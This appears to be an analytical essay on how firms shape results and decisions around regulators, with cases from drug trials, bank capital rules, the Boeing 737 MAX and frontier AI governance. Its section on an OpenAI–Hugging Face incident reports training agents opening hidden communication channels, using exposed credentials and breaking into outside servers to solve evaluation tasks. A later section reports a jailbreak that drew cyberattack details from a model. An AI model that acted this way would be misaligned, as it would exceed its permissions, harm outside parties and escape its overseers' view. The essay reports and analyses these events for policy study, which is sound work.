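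In *P-hacking in Clinical Trials and How Incentives Shape the Distribution of Results Across Phases* (2020), Jérôme Adda, Christian Decker and Marco Ottaviani looked for these patterns in results that sponsors had reported to ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public registry of trials. They studied phase II trials, which are the first serious test of whether a drug works, and phase III trials, which are larger and usually decide approval. Overall, they found no excess of results just past the threshold for statistical significance. They did find a jump at the threshold in phase III trials by smaller companies, but not in those by the ten largest.

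They also found that a larger share of results were significant in phase III than in phase II. This could be because companies tend to drop drugs that do badly in phase II, rather than because the higher commercial stakes in phase III lead them to report results more favorably.

A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 40 of 100 drugs work, and a trial gives a significant result for 70 percent of drugs that work and 5 percent of those that don't. In phase II, 28 of the working drugs and 3 of the others will have significant results, for a total of 31. If companies take only those drugs into phase III and run trials of the same quality, about 20 will have significant results again. The share of significant results rises from 31 percent in phase II to 64 percent in phase III, even though every company reported honestly.

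Adda and colleagues linked the trials of each drug across phases to estimate how much of the real increase came from this selective continuation. For the largest companies, it accounted for almost all of the increase. For smaller ones, part of the increase remained unexplained. Incentives could explain the difference, since a small company may have only one promising drug and may not survive its failure, while a large one has its reputation with the FDA to protect. Another possible explanation is that large companies have better statisticians and stricter internal checks.

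The test detects results that someone has moved a short distance or hidden, but it can miss unfair comparisons. A company that compares its drug with an unusually weak alternative may get a z-score of 4, too far above the significance threshold to look suspicious. A smooth graph is therefore evidence against one kind of favorable reporting, but it doesn't show that the trials were fair.

### The same trials, seen by the FDA and by doctors

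A company that wants a drug approved has to give the FDA the results of all its relevant trials, but can largely choose which ones to publish in medical journals. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had once reviewed drugs at the FDA, compared what the FDA and journal readers learned about the same trials. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, which he and his colleagues published in 2008, covered 12 antidepressants. In 2022, he and a different group made the same comparison for four newer ones.

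| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Positive, according to the FDA | 38 | 15 |
| Positive and published | 37 | 15 |
| Negative or questionable, according to the FDA | 36 | 15 |
| Published with that result made clear | 3 | 7 |
| Published as though positive | 11 | 2 |
| Not published | 22 | 6 |

In the published literature, 94 percent of the trials of the older drugs appeared positive, while the FDA judged 51 percent to be positive. For some of the 11 trials that were published as positive but that the FDA had not judged positive, the article highlighted a different result from the one the original plan had named as the main test. The FDA could see the switch because it had the plan, but the journal's readers usually couldn't. The published trials made the older drugs look about a third more effective than the complete set did, and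 the newer drugs about a fifth more effective.

This is unusually strong evidence, because the drugs, companies and patients were the same in both versions. The FDA received the unfavorable trials even though it could block the drugs, probably mainly because it had a legal right to all the data. Most of those trials didn't reach doctors, who couldn't block the drugs but whose opinion affected sales.

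That right is valuable even if every trial is reported honestly. The FDA has generally asked for two successful trials. If a drug does nothing, a trial has about a 2.5 percent chance of wrongly showing a significant benefit, so the chance that two trials both will is about 1 in 1,600. If the company can run ten trials and show only the best two, the chance rises to about 1 in 40. A reviewer who saw only two good trials would be badly misled, even if both reports were accurate. Seeing the eight failures as well would let the reviewer judge all ten together.

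### Before and after registration

Since about 2000, researchers have increasingly had to register a trial and name its main outcome before it begins. If registration prevents favorable reporting, the share of successful trials should have fallen. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin tested this in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015). They collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit on the main outcome. From 2000 on, only 2 of 25 did.

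Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance but none of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin also noticed that 12 of the later trials found a significant benefit on an outcome related to heart disease other than the main one. Without a registered plan, the researchers could have presented several of those outcomes as the main ones, and the success rate might have looked much like that of the earlier trials.

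The drop is too large to be chance, but registration may not explain all of it. Treatment for heart disease improved greatly over the same decades, so new drugs had to improve on better ordinary care. Researchers may also have tested the most promising ideas first. Since every trial was unregistered before 2000 and registered afterward, the study can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed around then. The trials were also publicly funded, and most of the researchers weren't trying to get a product approved. The study is therefore evidence that people who can choose their main result tend to choose a favorable one, but weaker evidence that companies do so because they fear a regulator.

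### Discretion, thresholds and access to data

The most reliable evidence on discretion comes from comparisons within the bank studies. In Germany, some banks estimated only the probability of default, while others also estimated how much they would lose and how much the borrower would owe at default. Behn and colleagues found a much greater mismatch between capital and actual losses where banks made more of the estimates themselves. The bias was also weaker for the few firms rated by an outside agency, because a supervisor could compare that rating with the bank's figure. This matches the American finding on listed companies. In each comparison, bias was smaller where banks had less room for judgment, even though the capital rules always rewarded low estimates.

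Firms can report results favorably without a sharp line, and a sharp line does not always lead them to do so, even though it lets a tiny change in a result have a large effect. The German formula for loans had no such line. Every reduction in the estimated risk saved some capital, and banks underestimated risk for safe and risky borrowers alike. Large companies' drug trials face a very sharp line, but Adda and colleagues found no jump in results at that line. A line probably does most harm when a firm can see how close it is and still adjust the number. A drug company that has registered its main outcome and must give the FDA its data has less freedom to do that than an AI developer that decides for itself when to stop improving its prompts and whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

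The line between the green and yellow zones even seems to have made some banks more careful. A bank's zone depended on actual trading losses, which the bank couldn't choose when it reported its risk, so the safest way to stay in the green zone was to report a high enough value at risk. A threshold for an AI model usually depends on the developer's own test score, which gives the developer the opposite incentive.

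Access to data helps a reviewer most when someone else can repeat the analysis. FDA statisticians can recalculate a trial's main result from individual patients' records. The German supervisors could inspect a bank's model as closely as they liked, but nobody knew a particular firm's true chance of default. Researchers could see the bias only by comparing several banks' estimates for the same firm, or by waiting to see how many firms defaulted. A reviewer of an unreleased AI model would normally have neither check, because only one company has tested the model and the harm the test is meant to predict has not happened.

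## Do firms move decisions to where the reviewer cannot reach?

A reviewer can have complete and honest data about a finished product and still be too late to change much about it. An aircraft maker chooses what kind of plane to build years before the regulator decides whether to approve it. A bank decides which company will own a loan before anyone works out how much capital the loan requires. These choices are usually legal, and firms often make them for reasons unrelated to the reviewer, so telling ordinary planning from avoidance requires some detail about how the choice was made.

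### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2011, facing a new, more fuel-efficient Airbus, Boeing decided to put larger engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new plane. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to approve the result, the 737 MAX, before American airlines could fly it. A separate FAA group would decide how much extra training pilots of the older 737 needed. Boeing wanted that group to choose Level B, which pilots could complete on a computer in a few hours. The alternative was training in simulators, which were scarce and cost millions of dollars each.

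The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how the goal of avoiding simulator training shaped the plane long before the FAA decided what training pilots would need. In December 2011, Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for every MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the old and new planes interchangeably. The program's chief engineer later called Level B training, which requires no simulator, "a design objective." The goal contributed to Boeing's decision to leave out a synthetic airspeed indicator, a safety feature that might have required simulator training. In July 2014, Boeing announced in a press release that pilots would not need a simulator course. The FAA did not make even a provisional decision until August 2016.

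By the time the FAA considered training, Boeing had designed the plane so that existing pilots would need little new training, and had promised this to its customers. Boeing pursued this goal openly, and the goal was legitimate, partly because familiar controls can prevent mistakes.

The larger engines made the nose pitch up during a sharp, high-speed turn that the FAA requires planes to handle smoothly. Boeing's main remedy was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. In May 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe it. They noted that if they emphasized that MCAS was new, "there may be greater certification and training impact." They agreed to keep using the name inside the company but to present the software to outsiders as an addition to the speed trim system, which the older 737 already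 had. A Boeing employee authorized to do certification work on the FAA's behalf approved the plan.

The description was technically accurate. Boeing says it repeatedly mentioned MCAS to the FAA by name and called it new, and the House committee accepts that the company did not hide the software's existence. But an international panel of aviation authorities found that disconnected groups at the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments. The panel thought a full account would probably have led the agency to demand a closer examination. The certification process produced 88 papers on particular issues with the MAX, none of them specifically about MCAS.

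The software then changed, and different parts of the FAA learned different things about it. The sequence below draws on the committee's findings and the facts Boeing admitted in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), which settled a criminal fraud charge.

| Date | What happened | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and finds the result "catastrophic" | Nothing, because no rule specifically required Boeing to share the test |
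| June 2015 | Boeing tells the training group that MCAS works only in sharp, high-speed turns | An accurate account of the design at the time |
| March 2016 | Boeing lets MCAS work at low speeds and move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6 | Airworthiness staff learn of the wider speed range, but the training group doesn't |
| November 2016 | Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX notices the wider range in a simulator | He and a colleague keep it from the training group |
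| July 2017 | The training group publishes its Level B decision, with no mention of MCAS | The group still believes the 2015 account |

In March 2016, on the morning the program's leaders approved the redesign, the chief technical pilot asked the training group for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. An FAA official who did not know about the redesign agreed. The committee could not determine whether the pilot knew about it. In November, after seeing MCAS operate at low speed, he told his colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". From then on, according to the settlement, the two deliberately withheld the change. They asked the training group to delete MCAS from its report, saying it operated only outside normal flight.

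In October 2018 and again in March 2019, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push a plane's nose down repeatedly until the plane crashed. The crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's criminal penalty of $243.6 million equaled its own estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training. Boeing also agreed to pay about $2.3 billion in compensation. In 2022, a jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of defrauding Boeing's airline customers. The government later reached a new agreement with Boeing, and a court dismissed the charge against the company in November 2025 (Department of Justice, *United States v. Boeing Company*). The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, rejected a challenge by the victims' families.

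The two official accounts differ on how far responsibility extends. The Department of Justice concluded that the deception was not widespread and that senior management had not facilitated it. The committee, whose Democratic staff wrote its report after an 18-month investigation, blamed financial pressure throughout the program. Both could be right, because the settlement concerned a crime by two employees that began in November 2016, while the committee examined a management goal set at the start of the program. The goal was not a deception, but it gave the two employees a strong reason to conceal the change.

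A law against misleading regulators therefore covers only the last part of what happened. To address the earlier part, the FAA would have had to ask, while Boeing could still cheaply change the design, which safety features the training goal ruled out. More legal power might not have helped, because the FAA could already refuse to approve the plane or require simulator training, and some of its staff knew about the wider speed range.

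Boeing also sometimes went ahead with a change before it had approval. In late 2018, it decided to remove copper foil that protected part of the 787's wings from lightning, and it built about 40 sets of wings without the foil before the FAA approved the change. The FAA office overseeing Boeing rejected it in February 2019, but managers reversed the decision a week later. One FAA official told the House committee that he thought Boeing was gaming the system, because it could now argue a refusal would waste millions of dollars. The agency's head of aviation safety saw nothing wrong. He said manufacturers could build what they liked at their own financial risk as long as they didn't deliver it without approval, and Boeing delivered none of these planes early. His argument works only if the firm believes that the reviewer will refuse when it should, rather than treat the money already spent as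 a reason to approve.

### Assets outside the bank

Before the 2007 financial crisis, banks moved risky assets into conduits, where the assets required less capital. A conduit was a separate company that a bank set up to buy loans and securities, and it paid for them by selling short-term debt called commercial paper. Investors bought the paper largely because the bank guaranteed it.

A bank generally needed $80 million of capital for $1 billion of ordinary loans on its own books. It needed the same amount if it moved the loans to a conduit and guaranteed investors against bad loans. But if it instead offered a liquidity guarantee, which officially covered only a shortage of cash, American rules before the crisis required at most $8 million. In practice, the two guarantees protected investors almost equally well. A liquidity guarantee lapsed once the assets were formally in default, but the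 conduit's commercial paper usually came due before then, so investors could still get their money back from the bank.

Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez studied these arrangements in *Securitization without Risk Transfer* (2013). Commercial banks had used conduits to hold assets worth $1.3 trillion, mostly with the kinds of guarantee that reduced their capital requirements. Banks with less capital relied more on these guarantees. When investors stopped buying the conduits' commercial paper in 2007, the banks had to honor the guarantees. They bore nearly all of the losses, so they had avoided most of the capital requirement while keeping most of the risk.

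Conduits also gave banks cheap funding, so capital rules were not the only reason to use them. But cheap funding doesn't explain why banks preferred the guarantee with the lower capital charge. Spanish and Portuguese regulators required the same capital whether assets were in a conduit or on a bank's books, and banks there largely avoided conduits. Two countries are a small sample, but the comparison suggests that banks elsewhere would have moved far fewer assets into conduits under the same rule.

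A bank with a conduit could report every number correctly and still get the lower capital requirement, unlike the German banks that underestimated their borrowers' chance of default. Better disclosure alone would not have fixed this, because supervisors had written the lower requirement into the rules.

### Choosing the question for a drug trial

A drug company can influence a trial's result before it enrolls the first patient. A company testing a new painkiller can compare it with a placebo, with the best existing treatment or with a low dose of that treatment. It can choose pain after two weeks or pain after six months as the endpoint, the main result the trial will measure. It can also exclude patients over 75, who may suffer more side effects. Each choice might have a good scientific or practical reason. But if the company chooses two weeks and excludes those patients, the trial will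 provide little evidence about older patients who need the drug for years, even if the company registers the trial, analyzes it properly and reports everything.

The FDA sees many of these choices early. A company must submit its plan before it tests a new drug in people, and the agency can halt a late-stage trial whose design clearly can't meet its stated aim. Before starting the large trials that usually decide approval, companies commonly meet with the agency to discuss the endpoint, the comparison treatment and the patients. They can also ask for a special protocol assessment, a formal review of a trial's design. If the agency agrees in writing that the design is adequate, it can withdraw its agreement only in limited circumstances, such as when a substantial new scientific concern arises.

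Companies have a strong reason to seek this advice because the FDA can refuse approval at the end. A company that has picked the wrong endpoint would much rather find out before spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a trial. In this case, a late veto encourages firms to show the reviewer their early decisions.

The arrangement has limits because the company still chooses which drugs to develop and for which diseases, and the FDA often accepts a comparison with a placebo even when a good treatment exists. Early agreement can also make it harder for the agency to object later. But a company generally has to notify the FDA before making an important change to a late-stage trial's plan. Boeing's training team had no comparable step that automatically sent the MCAS redesign to the FAA group relying on the old description.

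### What a release veto leaves to an AI developer

If a reviewer can veto only the public release of an AI model, the developer can train it, use it internally and perhaps share it with selected partners without permission. Unless the law clearly defines what counts as a new model, the developer may also decide which changes require another review.

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* described dangers that arise before release. A thief could steal a powerful model as soon as it exists. A few employees could misuse it in secret. The model might pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company. A test just before release does little about these dangers if the company has already used the model for months. METR also pointed out that training is harder to reverse than release. A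 developer can withdraw a model from public use, but someone might still steal the weights as long as the developer keeps them without strong security. METR still thought testing before release was probably necessary, but it asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use as well.

Internal use is also valuable. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers increasingly use their most capable models for safety-critical tasks and to automate parts of their own research. A developer whose release is vetoed could therefore still get much of what it wanted from the model.

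A veto that doesn't cover internal use can make developers more willing to test. In the earlier worked example, an optional test was worthwhile only if a vetoed project was still worth more than 60 to the developer. A developer that can use a blocked model to speed up its own research might value it at 65. Testing would then be worth 78 + 0.2 × 65 = 91, compared with 90 for not testing, but the dangerous model would still be running inside the company. Extending the veto to internal use could make skipping the test the better choice again, unless the law also barred the use of untested models.

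Partner access is harder to classify. A developer might offer a model to five universities for safety research or to 500 companies under contract. Neither is a public release in the ordinary sense, but the second could expose many more people to the model's mistakes. A law that covers only models available to the general public would give developers a reason to expand private access first. By the time they sought permission for a public release, hundreds of businesses might depend on the model and press the reviewer to grant it.

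Updates raise a similar problem, because a developer can give an approved model more training, better tools or more time to work on each question. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* reports that extra tools and supporting software can introduce dangerous capabilities, and that researchers have removed a model's safeguards through further training for as little as $200. Ten updates might each seem too small to need a review but together produce a much more capable system. In aviation, the Boeing 737 MAX was the twelfth variant of a plane that the FAA first certified in 1967, and it entered service under an amendment to an existing certificate. Reviewing changes this way can be safe, but only if the reviewer understands how the latest change interacts with the older ones.

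### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

In May, during training, many copies of OpenAI's models were working as agents on separate tasks, often with no permission to communicate or use the internet. Some discovered that they could use a shared system for installing software to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this in late May. But when the agents' activity caused an outage on July 4, the leaders who handled it did not understand how significant the messages were. They had the system rebuilt, and cybersecurity tests resumed.

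In one of these tests, agents had to break into pieces of software to retrieve hidden answers. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some agents that were stuck looked for solutions elsewhere. On July 10, one found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and over the next few days agents used these credentials and previously unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face's servers. They ran their own code on 41 production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion.

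A veto over public release would not have covered the main model. But developers routinely train research models that they never sell, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it kept this one internal to escape review. The incident is strong evidence that internal models can harm outsiders, but not that developers move models out of a reviewer's reach. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing before release.

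The break-in happened during a dangerous-capability evaluation, the kind of test that a reviewer would want a developer to run. OpenAI had reduced safeguards to see what the models could do. A law that required more of these tests, or earlier ones, could make similar accidents more likely unless it also set standards for containing the models.

Even requiring approval before internal use might have come too late to catch the first warning signs, which appeared during training. If the developer had been required to report unauthorized internet access, a reviewer could have learned of it in late May, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, provided that the team that noticed it recognized its importance. Outside evaluators later investigated the incident, but as Charnock and colleagues point out, outside tests have mostly examined models through external interfaces before release.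 An evaluator who only sent questions to the model probably would not have found messages hidden in OpenAI's software system.

### Designing for review and the cost of earlier gates

Decisions made before a review can also make a product safer. A developer that expects a strict biology evaluation might leave detailed information about dangerous viruses out of the training data. That could be cheaper and more reliable than later training the model to refuse questions about them. A reviewer that saw only the finished model might never know about the decision, even though the developer made it because it expected a review.

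Boeing designed the 737 MAX with two FAA decisions in mind. It knew that the FAA would test how the plane handled, so it worked on the tendency to pitch up years before the agency's decision. It also knew that the FAA would decide on pilot training, so it avoided features and descriptions that might make the plane seem new. Meeting the handling requirement addressed a real problem, although the software Boeing chose created another. A low training requirement, however, was only an indirect sign that pilots could fly the plane safely. Likewise, an AI developer that designs its model for a review will make it safer only to the extent that the reviewer's tests measure the real danger.

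One response is to review models earlier. The Centre for Future Generations wants governments to define systems that are too risky to build and to require safety guarantees before development begins. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist, so the reviewer would have to rely on forecasts or on rough measures such as the amount of computing power, and would probably stop some harmless projects and approve some dangerous ones. METR recommends better forecasting along with early tests, internal monitoring and stronger security.

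Earlier gates would also apply to many more models. Suppose a developer trains 20 large research models a year and releases three of them. If each review takes 21 days, reviews before release add up to nine weeks, while reviews before internal use add up to 60 weeks. Some reviews could run at the same time, but the reviewer would need far more staff or would have to spend less time on each model. Safety research would slow down too, because researchers sometimes build models with dangerous traits or without safeguards in order to study them. A developer could still avoid review by splitting a project into smaller training runs that each fall below the threshold.

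A less burdensome approach would be to require notice at the early stages and permission only at the later ones. Before a large training run, the developer would tell the reviewer what it planned to build, who would use it internally and which later changes it would treat as a new model. It would then have to report important changes to the plan, much as drug companies do. The reviewer could ask questions while the answers still mattered and step in if it saw a serious danger. Someone would also have to pass each notice to the people whose decisions depended on it. Boeing told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the wider range of MCAS, but nobody passed that information on to the people who needed it.

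## What have AI developers done so far when results had consequences?

Frontier developers have had little experience of an outside veto, but Anthropic spent more than two years under a rule of its own that could have had a similar effect. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, the company promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, so a bad enough test result could have required it to stop. But Anthropic's own executives judged the results, and the company could rewrite the policy, so its experience doesn't show how a developer would treat an outside reviewer. It does give some idea of what happens inside a company when staff know that a finding could cost the company a lot of money.

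### Pressure on the people judging the results

The most detailed account is by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy. He wrote the account in February 2026, when the company replaced that policy.

Karnofsky was most worried about two thresholds that Anthropic did not think its models had reached. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defined one as the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state program develop weapons such as biological or nuclear ones, and the other as the ability to dramatically speed up AI progress. Past either threshold, the company expected to need security that could stop foreign governments from stealing a model's weights. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky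 saw no plausible way to build that security in time without pausing AI development, perhaps for years, or slowing it down about as much.

Anyone who concluded that a model had crossed one of these lines would in effect have been telling Anthropic to stop while its competitors continued. Karnofsky wrote that there was enormous pressure to declare the models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgments, but he had felt the pressure himself.

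Karnofsky had pushed for about a year to change the policy, so he had a reason to emphasize its faults. But he was also admitting something unflattering about his employer and about an idea he had helped to promote. His account is good evidence that the pressure existed but weaker evidence that it had no effect, because people under pressure have trouble judging whether it has changed their minds. The German banks in the earlier studies underestimated their borrowers' risk with no sign that anyone had entered a lower number.

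The policy also gave staff more room for judgment over time. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company had originally specified its evaluations in advance and set aside 1 percent of computing power for elicitation. In October 2024 it replaced these rules with a general requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold and to match the effort a real attacker would make. It also extended the time allowed between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter deadline had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. These reasons are sensible, since a fixed test can soon become outdated, but pressure can do the most harm where staff rely on judgment, as it did at the banks.

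At a lower threshold, the same policy produced a lot of useful work. Anthropic had promised to make its models hard to jailbreak, meaning that their safeguards would be hard to get around, once the models might help people with basic technical training make weapons such as biological ones. Karnofsky said researchers gave priority to classifiers, automated filters that check what users ask and what the model answers, largely because of this promise. Engineers then had to build the filters into the products and keep their costs down, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and the firms that resold the models had to run the same filters. Karnofsky believed that Anthropic would not have achieved this without a policy very much like this one, although he wasn't sure the result was worth all the effort.

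Karnofsky thought the difference was that the goal for jailbreaks was ambitious but achievable, while the goals for the higher thresholds were not close to achievable. This fits the earlier worked example, in which a veto discouraged testing if it ended the project but not if it only required a repair. Crossing the lower threshold would have meant an expensive repair, after which Anthropic could sell the model, while crossing a higher one could have meant a long halt. Because the staff and the company were the same in both cases, the contrast is more informative than a comparison between two companies would be. However, Karnofsky described pressure on people's conclusions and did not report that anyone had skipped a test or kept doubts out of the record.

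### Safeguards without a finding

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3 (for AI Safety Level 3), without finding that a model had crossed the threshold that called for them. Version 2.2 of the policy allowed for this. To keep the ordinary safeguards, Anthropic had to show that a model was well short of the threshold, which required:

- a convincing account of the most likely ways someone could use the model to cause harm
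- tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills
- a demonstration that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get sufficiently useful results, even from a copy without its trained refusals
- a forecast of how much further training and better elicitation might improve the results before the next round of tests.

If Anthropic couldn't show all this, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic expected there might be a long period in which it couldn't show that a model was close to a threshold but couldn't rule out the risk either, and that is roughly what happened. By Karnofsky's account, the company activated the safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

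The decision was cautious, and it also shows how a missing-evidence rule can improve testing. In the worked example, the developer gained from a weak test because the reviewer treated a missed danger as a pass. Under Anthropic's rule, a test too weak to rule out a dangerous ability left the company with the more expensive safeguards. To avoid them, the company had to test well enough to convince its chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy.

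The decision also let Anthropic sell the model without first completing a very hard measurement. With the stronger safeguards in place, it had less commercial reason to find out whether the model had crossed the threshold. It kept working on the question anyway, which is evidence that it wasn't trying to avoid the answer. A developer with less interest in safety could adopt the safeguards and stop testing. The public would then be better protected but would know little more about the danger, and the next model's testers would have less earlier work to use.

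This approach would have worked much less well at the higher thresholds. When Anthropic upgraded to ASL-3, it also had to show in a further assessment that the model was well short of the next thresholds. If it had been unable to rule out the danger at those levels, it would have needed protections that Karnofsky thought nobody could build in time. Uncertainty alone might then have required a halt, and much would have depended on what executives would accept as well short of the thresholds.

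Anthropic also made its ASL-3 security standard easier to meet shortly before it had to meet it. Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025, when all the company's models were still under the lower standard. The updated standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. Anthropic said the main danger was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft by an employee. Karnofsky thought stopping such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available.

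The company's published explanation is reasonable. Even so, a developer that sets its own standard can relax it just before it applies, without testing less, hiding anything or misreporting a result. Under an external veto, the developer would have to meet the standard, persuade the reviewer to relax it, or find another way to avoid the consequences.

### Removing the consequences

Since version 3 of its policy took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it "cannot commit to following" the industry measures "unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

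| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If Anthropic can't rule out a dangerous ability | It acts as though the model has it | It explains its view of the risk in a published report |
| If it can't put strong enough safeguards in place | It withdraws the model or pauses training, unless temporary measures are as good | It promises to delay only in two situations involving competitors |
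| What its staff have to write | A case that the model is well short of the threshold, or that the safeguards are adequate | An assessment of the overall risk, whatever it is |
| Who makes the decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Usually the same two people |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its closest competitors can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. It later added that it might pause in other situations.

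The new Risk Reports are the part of the change most relevant to candor. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks. It intends them to be "direct, candid, and informative" and promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. Karnofsky expected people to find it easier to be honest in these reports because an unfavorable conclusion would no longer have such drastic consequences. Under the old policy, he said, the authors would constantly have had to argue that the models were below the thresholds or that the safeguards met the requirements.

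Critics of the change think companies will be less disciplined without the consequences. Karnofsky described their fear as being that companies will do the wrong thing when the time comes, and that flexible policies leave more room for motivated reasoning. He thought this was fair but incomplete. He also acknowledged that people inside Anthropic were debating whether its new safety goals, which it publishes in a roadmap and grades itself on, would have as much force as the old promise to delay. The policy does not force a company to write a good report or set itself difficult goals, and he hoped that comparison between companies would do so.

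Karnofsky replied that the threat of a halt had never made staff put safety goals above everything else. He thought most of the old policy's force came from everyone knowing that the company had publicly committed itself to a goal. Missing it would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and affect performance reviews. But if the threat of a halt added so little to people's efforts, it is a little hard to see why it put so much pressure on their judgment, as he says elsewhere. Perhaps the threat mattered less to an engineer improving a filter to meet a deadline than to an executive deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold, who had to think about how the answer would affect the company.

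Much of the pressure in Karnofsky's account came from the prospect of stopping alone. A legal veto that applied to every frontier developer would reduce that pressure, because a competitor with an equally dangerous model should have to stop too. Anthropic's experience is therefore a better argument against a rule that binds only one company than against a general veto. Anthropic thinks the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide whether each developer's safety case is adequate. Its experience could also understate the pressure a veto would create, since a developer couldn't relieve that pressure by rewriting the rule.

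### The order of June 2026

Four months later, the US government in effect blocked two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for selected partners working on cyber defense. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the planned release and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

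The finding that led to the order came from Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Its researchers had used a series of prompts to get Fable 5 to provide information about cyberattacks that the model was supposed to withhold. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with senior officials on June 11. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Fortune (2026) reported on June 14 that it was unclear whether the White House had asked Amazon to test the model or Amazon had done so on its own initiative.

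On the Friday, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. Fortune (2026) later reported that the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes. The department then issued an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

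The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored general access the next day. A group of Democratic senators later wrote to the administration asking it to explain its standards. Their letter, which Senator Mark Warner's office published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), refers to an undisclosed national security concern "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding".

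Anthropic's tests support that description. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the prompts had led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. CyberScoop reported that dozens of cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking the administration to "Free Fable". They thought models of this class were good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but not uniquely good. However, the government has not published its evidence, and Anthropic had an interest in showing that the finding was minor.

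The order led Anthropic to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The 90-minute deadline was far too short for this repair, which became part of an effort lasting more than two weeks, so in practice Anthropic could only withdraw the models or wait for the order. A longer deadline, perhaps with temporary restrictions on the affected features, might have brought the same repair with much less disruption.

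The standard matters as much as the deadline. Anthropic said that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because every developer's safeguards have such flaws. Such withdrawals would also give developers a reason not to look for the flaws. Suppose outside researchers find ten narrow jailbreaks in a model each year, and each has a 5 percent chance of leading to an order like this one. The developer then has a 40 percent chance of receiving at least one order that year. If it offers researchers bigger rewards and they find 20, the chance rises to 64 percent, even though each flaw the developer fixes makes the model safer.

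Anthropic objected to the process, but on the day of the order it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair and clear legal process based on technical facts.

### Did anyone disclose less afterward?

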